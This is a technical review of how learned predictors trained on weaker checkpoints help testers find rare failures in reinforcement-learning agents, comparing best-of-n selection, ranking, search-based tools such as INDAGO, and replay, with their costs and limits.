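Uesato and colleagues chose the number of layers and the number of neighbours using held-out training data, rather than trying several predictors in the search itself and keeping the one that found the most failures. They did this because a real tester has a fixed budget of runs and may want only one failure. A trial search that finds a failure has already done the tester's job, and the runs spent on unsuccessful trials should count against that budget.

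This can take many runs. Montero González tried each of the ten settings with the best AUROC in three searches of 50 runs, a total of 1,500 runs of the parking agent. At a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing would find about 21 failures in that many runs.

Choosing this way is also unreliable with only a few searches per setting. Two of the ten settings had identical prediction scores, which suggests they produced effectively the same model, yet one averaged 16.8 failures and the other 10.0. A tester who keeps the best of ten such results is partly selecting for luck. Montero González guarded against this by running the winner in 50 further searches, which produced the average of 19.1 in the table.

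Braszczyński also tested promising models against the agent, and noticed that models whose loss was similar on training data and held-out data did better in the search than models with high classification scores. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a poster about the work, compares a model with a small gap between the two losses, for which 62% of the chosen layouts led to failure, with a model with a large gap, for which 43% did. Two models for one parking agent are weak evidence, but comparing the losses requires no test runs, since training already produces both.

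## Choosing which tests to run

A predictor gives every initial condition a score. Testers spread their runs over many high-scoring conditions because the scores are only estimates. If the scores were perfect, it would be best to run the highest-scoring condition repeatedly. Testers either pick the conditions from a random pool or build them with a search algorithm.

### The ideal case

Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester who knew f∗, the true failure probability for every initial condition, would find a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly from the condition where f∗ is highest. No other condition gives a run a higher chance of failing, so no other strategy needs fewer runs on average.

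With a learned predictor f, this strategy can fail completely. The condition with the highest f may be hard to find, and its true failure probability may be low, because the predictor often overestimates the risk of the conditions it scores highest. For example, the humanoid's nearest-neighbour model scores unfamiliar poses near 50%. If the agent never falls from the chosen pose, the tester could repeat the run forever, so even a 10% chance of picking such a pose makes the expected number of runs infinite.

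### Best-of-n selection

Uesato and colleagues avoid this by choosing a new condition for every run:

1. Draw n initial conditions from their normal distribution.
2. Score all n with the predictor.
3. Run the agent once from the condition with the highest score.
4. If the agent passes, discard the pool and return to step 1. Stop at the first failure.

The pool size n controls how much the tester relies on the predictor. With n = 1, testing is random. As n grows, the chosen conditions come from a smaller fraction at the top of the predictor's ranking, so ranking errors there do more damage. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for Driving and n = 10,000 for Humanoid. They did not tune these values or the predictor's settings by running searches.

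### Why the gain cannot exceed n

Best-of-n selection can find failures at most n times as fast as random testing, however good the predictor is. To see why, take any small group of similar conditions. The chosen condition can come from this group only if at least one of the n draws did, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. Selection can therefore make a condition at most n times as likely as normal. If d(x) is the normal density of conditions and q(x) is the density of the chosen ones, then

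q(x) ≤ n × d(x)

chance that a chosen run fails = ∫ q(x) f∗(x) dx ≤ n × ∫ d(x) f∗(x) dx = n × p

Random testing needs 1/p runs per failure on average, and best-of-n selection needs at least 1/(n × p). Their ratio, the acceleration factor, is therefore at most n. It also cannot exceed 1/p, because finding a failure takes at least one run.

The factor is close to n only when dangerous conditions are so rare that most pools contain none. Suppose again that one pose in 10,000 is awkward, that the agent falls from awkward poses one time in eleven, and that the predictor always ranks them first. A pool of 1,000 contains an awkward pose 9.5% of the time, so the tester needs about 116 runs per fall. A pool of 10,000 contains one 63% of the time, so the tester needs 17 runs. A pool of 100,000 reduces the number to 11, and larger pools cannot reduce it further.

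Uesato and colleagues measured the same effect using pools one-tenth and ten times the original size. The table shows the median number of runs per failure across five agents and a rough acceleration factor calculated from those medians.

| Pool size n | Driving: runs per failure | Driving: factor | Humanoid: runs per failure | Humanoid: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 43 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 173 | 640 |
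| 10,000 | 3 | 330 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 100,000 | – | – | 11 | 10,000 |

Every factor is below n, and the returns diminish as the pool grows. The first tenfold increase in pool size cuts the number of runs by about four fifths in both domains. The second tenfold increase cuts it by less than half in Driving and by two thirds in Humanoid.

The humanoid's factor of 640 at n = 1,000 also implies that more than half of its falls start from the 0.2% of poses that the predictor scores highest. Choosing the highest-scoring pose from a pool of 1,000 makes a pose outside that 0.2% at most 135 times as likely to be tested as choosing at random would. If half of all falls started from these lower-scoring poses, the factor could be at most about 570. This is good evidence that the humanoid's risk depends heavily on its starting pose, as the method requires.

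Larger pools take longer to score. The humanoid search took about 11 seconds per run, compared with about 2.5 seconds for random testing, so scoring 10,000 poses probably took around 8 seconds. At that rate, pools of 100,000 would reduce the search from 33 runs to 11 but lengthen it from 6 minutes to about 16. That tradeoff would be well worth it for a tester with a physical robot, but might not be for one with a fast simulator.

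Xu and colleagues use a simpler version, which they call ranking. They draw one pool of 3,000 conditions and run the 50 with the highest scores. Ranking can find at most 60 times as many failures as 50 random runs, because it cannot find more failures than the whole pool contains. It suits agents that fail in a few percent of runs. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs, running the entire pool would have a 97% chance of producing no failures, so the tester would need a much larger pool.

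### Building new conditions

A search algorithm can find conditions that a random pool would almost never contain. It changes a condition step by step to raise the agent's predicted chance of failure, and the tester runs the agent only from the final condition. Biagiola and Tonella built two such searches into INDAGO.

Hill climbing starts from one condition and makes several altered copies of it. It scores them, keeps the best condition, which may be the original, and repeats until it reaches a time limit. Biagiola and Tonella set the limit at 5 seconds per condition for the parking agent and the humanoid, and 30 seconds for the car.

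The genetic algorithm works on a population of conditions. In each round it keeps the best ones, then fills the remaining places by picking high-scoring pairs, sometimes swapping settings between them, and altering the resulting conditions. It occasionally replaces the worst members to keep the population from becoming too uniform. When time runs out, it returns the condition with the highest score.

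Both searches can use the predictor's gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as each setting changes. INDAGO changes the setting that affects the score most, in the direction that raises the score. The size of the change is random, and too large a change can lower the score, so the search scores the new condition before deciding whether to keep it.

Both can also start from failures recorded in the training log. The finished agent may have only barely learned to handle the conditions that caused them, so a small change could make it fail again.

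Biagiola and Tonella illustrate this with a parking layout. The target is space 20, and parked cars occupy spaces 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19. The agent's car starts in the centre with a heading of 0.0, where 1 is a full turn. Suppose the agent failed here during training but now parks successfully. If the gradient is steepest for the heading, and positive, the search might increase the heading to 0.5, which turns the car away from the target. The agent may then be unable to turn it around and park at the right angle.

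The genetic algorithm could also combine this layout with a second one that has its target at space 15, a heading of 0.5, and cars in spaces 1, 3 and 9. Swapping everything except the targets produces one layout with its target at space 20 and cars in spaces 1, 3 and 9, and another with its target at space 15 and cars in spaces 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 and 19. If the second layout's target had been space 13, the swap would have put a parked car there, and INDAGO would have rejected the resulting layout.

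### What INDAGO found

Biagiola and Tonella compared these searches with random testing, replaying recorded failures, and sampling, their version of best-of-n selection. Sampling and the searches had the same amount of time to produce each condition. The table shows how many of 100 conditions made the agent fail, averaged over ten repetitions. Both searches used the gradient and started from recorded failures.

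| Agent | Random | Sampling | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 | 31 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 | 13 |

INDAGO's main reported result is that it finds 50% more failures than sampling. That figure is for hill climbing, averaged over the three agents. Hill climbing found more failures than sampling for the humanoid and the car, but no more for the parking agent. The genetic algorithm found almost four times as many failures as sampling overall.

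They recommend hill climbing because its failures were more varied. To measure variety, they grouped similar failures into clusters and calculated two numbers. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread:

entropy = −(sum over clusters of s × log₂ s) / log₂ k

Here s is a cluster's share of the method's failures and k is the number of clusters. Entropy is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly. With two clusters, a 9-to-1 split gives 0.47.

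By these measures, the failures hill climbing found were on average 78% more diverse in their initial conditions than those sampling found, and 74% more diverse in the agent's behaviour. The genetic algorithm found 27 parking failures, but nearly all were of one kind. The entropy of their initial conditions was 0.02, compared with 0.93 for the 13 that hill climbing found. These measures can be coarse, however, as the parking figures imply that the clustering divided the initial conditions into only about two groups.

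The humanoid and car simulators are partly random, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each condition ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed in more than half the runs. An awkward pose that causes a fall one time in eleven would almost never count as a failure. We can therefore learn little from their results about conditions that only occasionally cause failures, which may be the main concern with a very reliable agent.

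Much of the improvement came from starting with recorded failures. When the searches started from random conditions, none found significantly more failures than sampling for the parking agent or the car. For example, hill climbing with the gradient found 6 parking failures and 2 car failures, while sampling found 13 and 5.

### Replaying recorded failures

A simpler method is to run the agent again from the starting points of recorded failures. Uesato and colleagues tried this with their humanoids, beginning with the failures of the least noisy copies and taking the most recent first. The median agent fell after about 10,000 runs, which is about a tenth as many as random testing needed but 300 times as many as best-of-n selection.

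Replay can also find no failures, because an agent may learn to handle every condition it failed in training and still fail elsewhere. This happened with one of the five humanoids, so Uesato and colleagues had to switch to random testing. That brought the expected total to 220,000 runs, more than random testing alone needed for any of the five. In Driving, none of the few training tracks that were also in the test distribution caused a crash.

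Biagiola and Tonella's parking agent, in contrast, still failed in 31 of 100 replayed layouts, more than either search found. For their second set of agents, trained under simplified conditions, replay found at most 2 failures in 100. Replay is still worth trying first because it needs no predictor and developers can use it to check whether old weaknesses remain.

### Counting rediscovered failures

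A search that starts from recorded failures may return them unchanged. Hill climbing keeps its starting condition if no altered copy scores higher, or if it cannot build a valid copy in time. Because the predictor learned from those same failures, it may already score them near the top. Each returned failure then looks like a success of the search, although replaying the recorded failures would have found it without a predictor.

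Xu and colleagues therefore count only novel failures. A failure is novel if its initial condition differs from every failing condition in the training log, after rounding each number to four decimal places.

In tests of the DonkeyCar agent, an average of 36.8 of the 50 roads proposed by the genetic algorithm made the car fail, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of recorded failures and only 3.8 were novel. Ranking with the same predictor found 12.2 novel failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the search never moved away from known failures because the predictor was so good at recognising the danger around them.

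Biagiola and Tonella found their 42 car failures with a similar search and did not report how many were exact copies. They did check whether the searches and replay found failures in the same clusters, using Gini purity, the chance that two failures drawn from one cluster came from the same method. For the genetic algorithm and replay, purity was 73% for the car's initial conditions, but complete mixing of the 42 search failures and 13 replay failures would give 64%. The car failures found by the search may therefore overlap a good deal with the recorded ones. For parking, purity was 82% and complete mixing would give about 50%, so the search does seem to have found different failures there.

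Xu and colleagues count a failure as novel unless it is an exact copy of another. Moving a parked car's starting position by a millimetre is therefore enough to produce a novel failure, even if the agent makes the same mistake. To account for this, they also cluster the failures by what happened during the run, such as how the car drifted from the centre of the road, and compare how many clusters each predictor's failures cover. The result depends on the number of clusters, so they repeat the comparison for every number from 2 to 40. With ranking, failures found by their world model covered the most clusters at almost every number for parking and the humanoid. For the car, some simpler predictors did better when there were only a few clusters.

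### Searching for different failures

INDAGO-Nexus, by Bartlett and colleagues, searches for varied tests by scoring each candidate on its predicted chance of failure and its distance from the tests already chosen. The search evolves 50 candidates, starting from recorded failures, for up to 50 generations. It then adds one candidate to the chosen tests and starts again.

The two scores often conflict, since the most dangerous candidate may closely resemble a test already on the list. The search therefore looks for the Pareto front, the candidates that cannot be improved on one score without losing on the other. Bartlett and colleagues usually got the most varied failures by choosing the knee point of this front, where a small gain on one score would mean a large loss on the other. In one version of the parking search, choosing the knee point led to 7 distinct failures, compared with 4 from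 choosing the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure.

Distinct failures were counted by clustering the agent's movements in failed runs. Over 50 repetitions, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 distinct parking failures to INDAGO's 5 (40% more) and 5.5 distinct car failures to INDAGO's 3 (83% more). Both found a median of 1 distinct humanoid failure. However, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer parking failures in total (10 against 14.5) and fewer humanoid falls (1 against 2).

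These gains may overstate what the second score adds. Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO's genetic algorithm, although Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing for finding varied failures. The car results also varied widely between repetitions. When Xu and colleagues tested INDAGO-Nexus on parking, it found 5.7 novel failures in 50 runs, barely more than the 5.4 found by an ordinary genetic algorithm guided by a single small network.

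### When ranking is the better choice

Xu and colleagues give the clearest comparison between ranking and search, because they used the same predictors for both and excluded exact copies. The table shows the average number of novel failures in 50 runs with the combined scores of ten world models.

| Agent | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
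| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Car | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Hill climbing worked best for parking and ranking for the car, while the differences for the humanoid could be due to chance. Combining ten models also helped, as the best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7 with a single world model. Selection favours conditions that a predictor overrates, and ten separately trained models are less likely to overrate the same ones.

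Biagiola and Tonella had instead argued that search suits the car, because a random road often breaks the rules and altering a valid one saves time, while sampling works well for parking, because valid layouts are easy to generate. But Xu and colleagues found that altering roads can also be slow. Many recorded failures were close to the limits of what the rules allow, and hill climbing repeatedly failed to build a valid road nearby. Proposing and testing 50 roads this way took 30 to 40 hours, while ranking took less than half an hour.

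Ranking is therefore a sensible default. It is simple, it rarely returns a recorded failure, and it draws conditions from the distribution the agent normally faces, so the agent could plausibly encounter the failures it finds. It is especially suitable when valid conditions are easy to generate but hard to alter. Search is more attractive when dangerous conditions are so rare that even a very large pool would miss them, provided the tester removes copies of recorded failures before running the tests. None of these comparisons used an agent that fails as rarely as the 2018 humanoid, on which only best-of-n selection has been tried. With either approach, it makes sense to keep some runs for random testing in case the predictor is wrong.

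### Choosing tests without a predictor

A tester without access to the training log can still use knowledge of the task. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) propose Prior Random Testing, which prioritises conditions that make the task harder while keeping the tests varied. In parking, for example, a tester might favour layouts with cars on both sides of the target. They reason that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, so its rewards are of little help in finding failures, but the difficulty of the task is still useful.

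Lin and colleagues report that, on four benchmarks, their method cut the amount of testing needed by more than half compared with random testing, and was among the best at finding a first failure with little testing. This reduction is much smaller than those in the 2018 experiments, though the agents were different. The method also depends on the same things being difficult for people and agents. A learned predictor can detect weaknesses that nobody expected, as long as weaker versions of the agent had them too.

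## How much testing the predictor saves

The strongest evidence on savings comes from the failure search that Uesato and colleagues ran on five agents in each of two domains. The predictor cut the number of test runs needed to find a first failure by a factor of 198 for the median Driving agent and 3,100 for the median Humanoid agent. It cut the hours needed, including the time to train the predictor, by factors of 27 and 61. None of these figures include the work of collecting the training log.

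### The 2018 failure search

Uesato and colleagues measured the amount of testing needed as the average number of runs until the first failure. For each agent, they estimated this average from five million random runs and 20,000 runs chosen by the predictor. The table shows the median agent, with the range across all five in brackets.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, runs per failure | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
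| Best-of-n selection, runs per failure | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Acceleration factor | 198 (65–250) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

The last row is the median of the five agents' factors, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the medians above it. Five million random runs of the median humanoid produce about 45 falls, so its failure rate is uncertain by about 15%. This error matters little because even the smallest of the five factors is in the thousands.

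For Humanoid, the researchers used a predictor to compare each agent's saved checkpoints and tested the one that seemed most reliable, rather than the final version. The amount of testing reported above excludes the runs spent on that comparison. Choosing checkpoints this way probably didn't inflate the predictor's results, since it favoured checkpoints that rarely fell from the poses the predictor rated dangerous.

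### From runs to hours

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Search with a trained predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Training the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gain in time, search only | 147 | 770 |
| Gain in time, including training | 27 | 61 |

The humanoid gain drops from 3,100 to 61 partly because scoring raises the time per run from 2.5 to about 11 seconds. The rest of the drop comes from training, which takes 70 of the 76 minutes. An appendix to the same paper gives shorter training times of 4.5 and 50 minutes, which would raise the gains to about 29 and 82, respectively.

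Training happens only once, so the gain grows with the number of failures the tester wants. Finding ten falls would take 70 minutes of training and 60 minutes of searching, compared with 770 hours of random testing, so the gain would be about 355. For 100 falls, it would be about 690. The gain also grows when test runs are slower. If each humanoid run took ten minutes, the gain for the first fall would be about 2,700, because training and scoring would take up a much smaller share of the total time.

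Running simulations in parallel reduces the time the predictor saves. The 77 hours appear to be for a single processor, since elsewhere in the paper eight million humanoid runs take 231 CPU-days, which is also 2.5 seconds each. With the 32 processors the developers used to train the agent, random testing would find a fall in about 2.4 hours on average. The predictor would still need 70 minutes of training on one GPU before the search could begin, so the tester would find the first fall only about twice as fast. In Driving, the developers trained the agent on 100 processors. If the 2.7 hours are also for one processor, random testing on all 100 would find a crash in under two minutes, which is less time than the predictor takes to train. The predictor still saves computation in Humanoid, but it saves the most time where testers can't add more simulators, as with physical robots.

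### A cost formula

The cost of each method can be written as

cost with a predictor = D + T + k × m × (n × s + r)

cost of random testing = k × r / p

where

- D is the cost of collecting the training data
- T is the cost of training the predictor
- k is the number of failures the tester wants
- m is the average number of predictor-chosen runs per failure
- n is the number of candidates scored before each run
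- s is the cost of scoring one candidate
- r is the cost of one test run
- p is the agent's overall failure rate.

D and T are spent only once, and each failure found then saves r/p − m × (n × s + r). The predictor saves time overall once these savings add up to more than D + T. For the humanoid with a free log, D is 0, T is 70 minutes, and finding each fall takes 33 × (8 + 2.5) seconds, or about 6 minutes.

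D is close to zero only if the developers recorded the initial conditions and outcomes during training. A tester who evaluates somebody else's agent may have a few checkpoints and no training log. The table shows what it would take to collect as much data as Uesato and colleagues used, assuming the new data would produce an equally good predictor.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to collect the data | 150,000 | 200,000 |
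| Time on one processor | 405 hours | 140 hours |
| Random runs to find the first failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failures needed before the predictor is cheaper | About 150 | 2 |

In both domains, collecting the predictor's training data would take more runs than finding the first failure by random testing. The humanoid predictor would make up for those runs by the second fall, because random testing takes 110,000 runs to find each fall. The Driving predictor would need to find about 150 crashes to do the same, because random testing already finds crashes in relatively few runs.

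A smaller dataset might be enough. If 50,000 runs of weak checkpoints produced an equally good predictor, finding the first fall would take less than half as many runs in total as random testing. Uesato and colleagues report no results for smaller datasets, so it is unclear how much smaller the dataset could be.

Collecting the data makes more sense when developers want many failures, for example to retrain the agent on them, or when they plan to test many versions. With two versions of the humanoid, finding one fall in each would save at least as much testing as collecting the data took, if the predictor works equally well for both.

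Expensive real-world tests can also justify the cost of a predictor, but only if its training data comes from a cheaper source. Suppose a humanoid run costs 1 cent in a simulator and $50 on a physical robot. Random testing on the robot would cost $5.5 million per fall. Collecting 200,000 simulated runs and then testing 33 chosen poses on the robot would cost $3,650, if falls in the simulator predicted falls on the robot equally well. Collecting those 200,000 runs on the robot instead would cost $10 million.

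A tester can also limit the damage from a bad predictor. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor, so that the total number of runs is never more than twice what random testing alone would need. In a failure search, alternating random and predictor-chosen runs gives the same guarantee. For the median humanoid, this would raise the average from 33 runs to about 66, still far fewer than the 110,000 that random testing needs. The guarantee covers only the test runs, so the data and training would still be wasted if the predictor failed.

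### Failures found in 50 runs

Xu and colleagues measured savings differently, by giving each method 50 test runs and counting the novel failures it found, leaving out exact copies of failures in the log. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. Each predictor combines ten models of the same type and uses whichever search method worked best for it.

| Agent | Best method without a predictor | Best rival predictor | World model |
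|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 4.0 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Car (DonkeyCar) | 0.7 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The methods without a predictor are random testing and two versions of MDPFuzz, a tool that runs every candidate in the simulator and uses the results to decide what to try next. Random testing found 0.5 parking failures.

The world model found 29% more failures than the best rival predictor for parking, 22% more for the humanoid and 79% more for the car. The differences for parking (p = 0.019) and the car (p = 0.005) are statistically significant, but the difference for the humanoid is not (p = 0.10).

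When each method used a single model, the world model outperformed the best rival by 10.2 to 5.4 for parking, 12.7 to 11.7 for the humanoid and 7.7 to 6.3 for the car. For the humanoid, combining ten models therefore helped more than switching to a world model.

Xu and colleagues also report how many runs each search took to find its first failure, which is closer to the 2018 measure. With the world model, the median was between 1.5 and 12.5 runs, depending on the agent and the search method. With other predictors it was between 1 and 48, and some combinations found no failure in 50 runs. Random testing needs about 70 runs to find a failure in parking.

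### An unexplained result for the car

The random-testing results should roughly match the failure rates that Xu and colleagues measured when they re-ran logged conditions with the finished agents. For parking, the measured rate was 1.4%, so 50 runs should produce 0.7 failures on average, close to the 0.5 they found. For the humanoid, the rate was 6.6%, so the expected number is 3.3, consistent with the 4.0 found by the best method without a predictor. For the car, the rate was 12.8%, so the expected number is 6.4, but no method without a predictor averaged more than 0.7. Over ten repetitions, random testing should have produced about 64 car failures, but it produced at most 7.

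The gap is too large for bad luck to explain. Excluding copies of logged failures can't explain it either, because a randomly generated road would almost never match a logged one. Even of the logged roads that the car had passed during training, about 6% led to failure when re-run. At that rate, we would still expect about three failures in 50.

The most likely explanation is that newly generated roads are easier than those in the log. Biagiola and Tonella found only about one failure per 100 random roads, although their stricter way of counting failures may explain part of this. The ranking results also suggest that the new roads are easier. If 12.8% of them led to failure, a pool of 3,000 would contain about 380 such roads, and a predictor as accurate as the world model was on logged roads would normally find more than 20 of them in its top 50. The world model found 12.2. Xu and colleagues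 do not discuss the discrepancy, so its cause remains unknown.

This leaves the savings in testing the car very uncertain. The world model found at least 17 times as many failures as random testing if the measured 0.7 is right, but about twice as many if the car fails on 12.8% of random roads.

### When 50 runs repay the training

Xu and colleagues compare failures per run, not per hour, so their comparison leaves out the time to train ten world models. Training the models one after another takes about 3.3 hours for parking or the humanoid and 10 hours for the car.

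Scoring adds little time, because the tester ranks the candidates once for all 50 runs, and ranking 3,000 candidates with ten models takes about 30 seconds. Ranking and the test runs together take 2 to 30 minutes, depending on the agent. The genetic algorithm takes between 25 minutes and two hours, and hill climbing takes 30 to 60 minutes for parking and the humanoid.

The formula gives the test length at which the predictor and random testing would take equally long to find the same number of failures. The car appears twice because its failure rate on random roads is uncertain.

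| Agent (random failure rate) | Failures in 50 chosen runs | Random runs to find as many | Break-even length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (1.4%) | 14.5 | 1,040 | 15 seconds |
| Humanoid (6.6%) | 21.5 | 330 | 45 seconds |
| Car, if 1.4% | 12.2 | 870 | 45 seconds |
| Car, if 12.8% | 12.2 | 95 | 13 minutes |

The car's runs took roughly 30 seconds each, below both break-even lengths, so random testing would have found 12 car failures sooner than testing with the ten world models, counting the time to train them. Using the models for several rounds of testing would spread that training time across the rounds. Training a single model would take less time, but it would find fewer failures in each round.

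### Why the gains are larger when failures are rarer

A predictor can find failures at most 1/p times as fast as random testing, where p is the agent's failure rate. That limit is ten times for an agent that fails once in ten runs, even with a perfect predictor, and 100,000 times for one that fails once in 100,000 runs, or the pool size if that is smaller.

| Experiment | Random runs that fail | Chosen runs that fail | Gain | Highest possible gain |
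|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 2018 | 0.0009% | 3% | 3,100 | 10,000 |
| Driving, 2018 | 0.1% | 20% | 198 | 1,000 |
| Parking, 2026 | 1.4% | 29% | 21 | 71 |
| Humanoid, 2026 | 6.6% | 43% | 6.5 | 15 |

The 2026 humanoid failed in 43% of its chosen runs and the 2018 humanoid in 3%. The gain was still almost 500 times larger in 2018, because the failure rate in random runs was about 7,000 times lower. A larger gain therefore doesn't show that a predictor is better.

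The two sets of results can't be combined because the agents, tasks and measures differ. The 2018 figures count runs until the first failure, while the 2026 figures count novel failures in 50 runs. So we can't assume, for example, that a world model would add 29% to the 2018 gains.

Bartlett and colleagues report that INDAGO-Nexus cut the time to find a failure by up to 67% compared with INDAGO. INDAGO already uses a predictor, so this figure does not measure how much time either tool saves over random testing.

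## When weaker agents stop predicting stronger ones

All of these savings depend on weaker agents failing in roughly the same situations as the finished agent. If they fail in different situations, using a predictor can be worse than not using one.

### How an old weakness can hide a current one

As an invented example, suppose that there are two dangerous types of initial condition and that neither agent ever fails from any other.

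| | Share of conditions | Weak agent fails in | Strong agent fails in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1% | 20% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Type B | 0.1% | 2% of runs | 1% of runs |

The weak agent fails about once in 500 random runs, and 99% of its failures are from type A. The strong agent fails once in 100,000 random runs, always from type B.

A predictor that learned the weak agent's failure probabilities perfectly would rank type A first, type B second and everything else last. Suppose the tester uses it for best-of-1,000 selection on the strong agent. A pool of 1,000 contains ten type A conditions on average, so the tester almost always runs one of those, and the agent passes. The tester runs a type B condition only if the pool contains at least one of them and no type A:

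chance of running type B = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ − 0.989¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no type A, and the second is the chance that it contains neither type. Since the strong agent fails in 1% of type B runs, the search needs about 3.6 million runs per failure, 36 times as many as random testing. If the predictor had ranked type B first, the search would have needed about 158 runs per failure.

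Standard checks could easily miss this problem. The predictor ranks type B above 98.9% of all conditions, so its AUROC on the strong agent would be 0.99, even though the top of the ranking is all type A.

A smaller pool would avoid most of the damage:

| Pool size | Runs per failure | Compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 9 times faster |
| 100 | 2,800 | 35 times faster |
| 500 | 38,000 | 2.6 times faster |
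| 1,000 | 3.6 million | 36 times slower |

A pool of 100 contains no type A about 37% of the time, so type B can sometimes rank first. In the 2018 experiments, searches with larger pools found failures faster in both domains, even at ten times the default pool size. This is good evidence that mastered conditions did not fill the top of those rankings.

### Why weaknesses change

Agents learn from their failures, and they get the most practice on the conditions where they fail most. In the example, the weak agent fails from type A 100 times as often as from type B, which gives training far more opportunity to correct type A. The predictor learns from the same failures, so it is best at predicting the ones that training is most likely to have removed. This does no harm if training reduces every failure rate by the same proportion, because the ranking of conditions then stays the same.

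Exploration noise, not a weakness in the agent, caused some of the recorded failures. Uesato and colleagues found that their Driving agent failed about half as often when it always took its most likely action as when it chose actions partly at random. This suggests that about half of the noisy agent's failures depended on the noise.

Greater skill can also change which conditions are hard. A humanoid that can barely stand may fall from any leaning pose. Once it learns to catch itself with a step, the lean may matter less than whether it has a leg free to step with. It still falls from some leaning poses, but ranking those poses by risk would give a different order than before.

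A stronger agent may also do things that no weaker version did. The car that Biagiola and Tonella tested earns more reward for finishing the track sooner. As it improves, it may drive faster and leave the road on bends that a slower version took safely. The log of earlier runs would record those bends as safe. Some failures of language models also become more common as the models grow more capable.

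Finally, developers may change the training conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did for Driving. They trained the agent on sharper turns, which reduced its failure rate about 20-fold but meant that the training log came from different tracks than the test. The predictor still worked, so the features that made the harder tracks dangerous evidently also mattered on ordinary ones.

### Robustness can fall as training continues

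Later checkpoints are not always stronger. Uesato and colleagues ran each of their 50 humanoid checkpoints 160,000 times. The failure rate rose between some checkpoints and fell between others, and the final checkpoint was not among the most reliable. Average reward, in contrast, usually rises fairly steadily during training.

Training may rarely include the failures it would need to correct. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only two or three times in the 275,000 episodes of training. Because the agent has so few falls to learn from, its failure rate can drift while its average reward continues to improve.

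Some of the measured variation is probably chance. An agent with that failure rate would fall 1.5 times in 160,000 runs on average, with a 23% chance of not falling at all. The measurements can therefore separate good checkpoints from bad ones, but can't reliably rank the best ones.

Because robustness rises and falls during training, the finished agent may share more weaknesses with a checkpoint from halfway through than with the one just before it. Recording the agent's recent failure rate would help the predictor account for these changes, but that rate is hard to estimate once failures are very rare.

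### How many recorded failures are stale

Xu and colleagues counted stale labels by running the finished agents once from each of several thousand logged conditions and checking which recorded outcomes still held. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Conditions re-run | Outcomes that changed | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Share of recorded failures that now passed |
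|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 | About 60% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 | About 59% |
| Car | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 | About 38% |

The share of all outcomes that changed makes the logs look more reliable than they are, because most recorded outcomes are passes and most passes stay passes. The predictor depends most on the recorded failures, and more than half of those no longer held for the parking agent and the humanoid.

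Even so, the old failures help predict new ones. The parking agent failed in about 40% of the layouts logged as failures and in 0.5% of those logged as passes, a ratio of almost 90. For the humanoid and the car, the ratio is about ten.

An outcome can change between runs even if the agent hasn't. If an agent falls from a certain pose half the time, two runs from that pose will have different outcomes half the time. If chance is the only cause, failures should become passes about as often as passes become failures. The humanoid's counts, 439 and 406, fit this pattern, but they would also fit an agent that had lost some weaknesses and gained about as many new ones. Single runs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

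The parking results are easier to interpret. Far more failures became passes than the reverse, and Biagiola and Tonella treat the parking simulator as deterministic, meaning the same agent always gets the same result from the same layout. Most of the changes therefore probably came from learning or from the exploration noise used in training.

Stale labels had little effect on the predictors' scores. When Xu and colleagues replaced the logged outcomes in the test sets with new ones, their world model's AUPRC fell from 0.156 to 0.120 for parking and from 0.210 to 0.198 for the humanoid, and rose from 0.393 to 0.422 for the car. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.015. The AUPRC for parking fell mostly because failures became rarer. Relative to a random ranking, it improved from about six times as high to about nine times.

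These results are encouraging, but they are only a limited test of whether weaker agents' failures predict those of stronger ones. The finished parking agent fails about half as often as the agents in its log, and the other two fail about as often as those in theirs. The 2018 humanoid improved far more during training, and it is the best evidence that a predictor can still work after such an improvement, since 33 runs chosen with the predictor were enough to find a fall.

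### When replaying old failures no longer works

Replay found no falls for one of the five 2018 humanoids, but the predictor found falls for all five. A condition that made a weaker agent fall can therefore be safe for a stronger one while similar conditions remain dangerous. A predictor can find those similar conditions because it learns from the whole log.

Biagiola and Tonella tested this directly with their second set of agents. They simplified the training conditions so that these agents would learn to handle the conditions they had failed in. They removed the parked cars from the parking task and cut the variation in the humanoid's starting pose to a third. For the car, they used roads with only two curves and limited the sharpest curve to 130 degrees. The table shows how many of 100 conditions made each agent fail. The hill-climbing searches started from random conditions, so they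 used the old failures only through the predictor.

| Agent | Random testing | Replay | Hill climbing, pass/fail predictor | Hill climbing, near-miss predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
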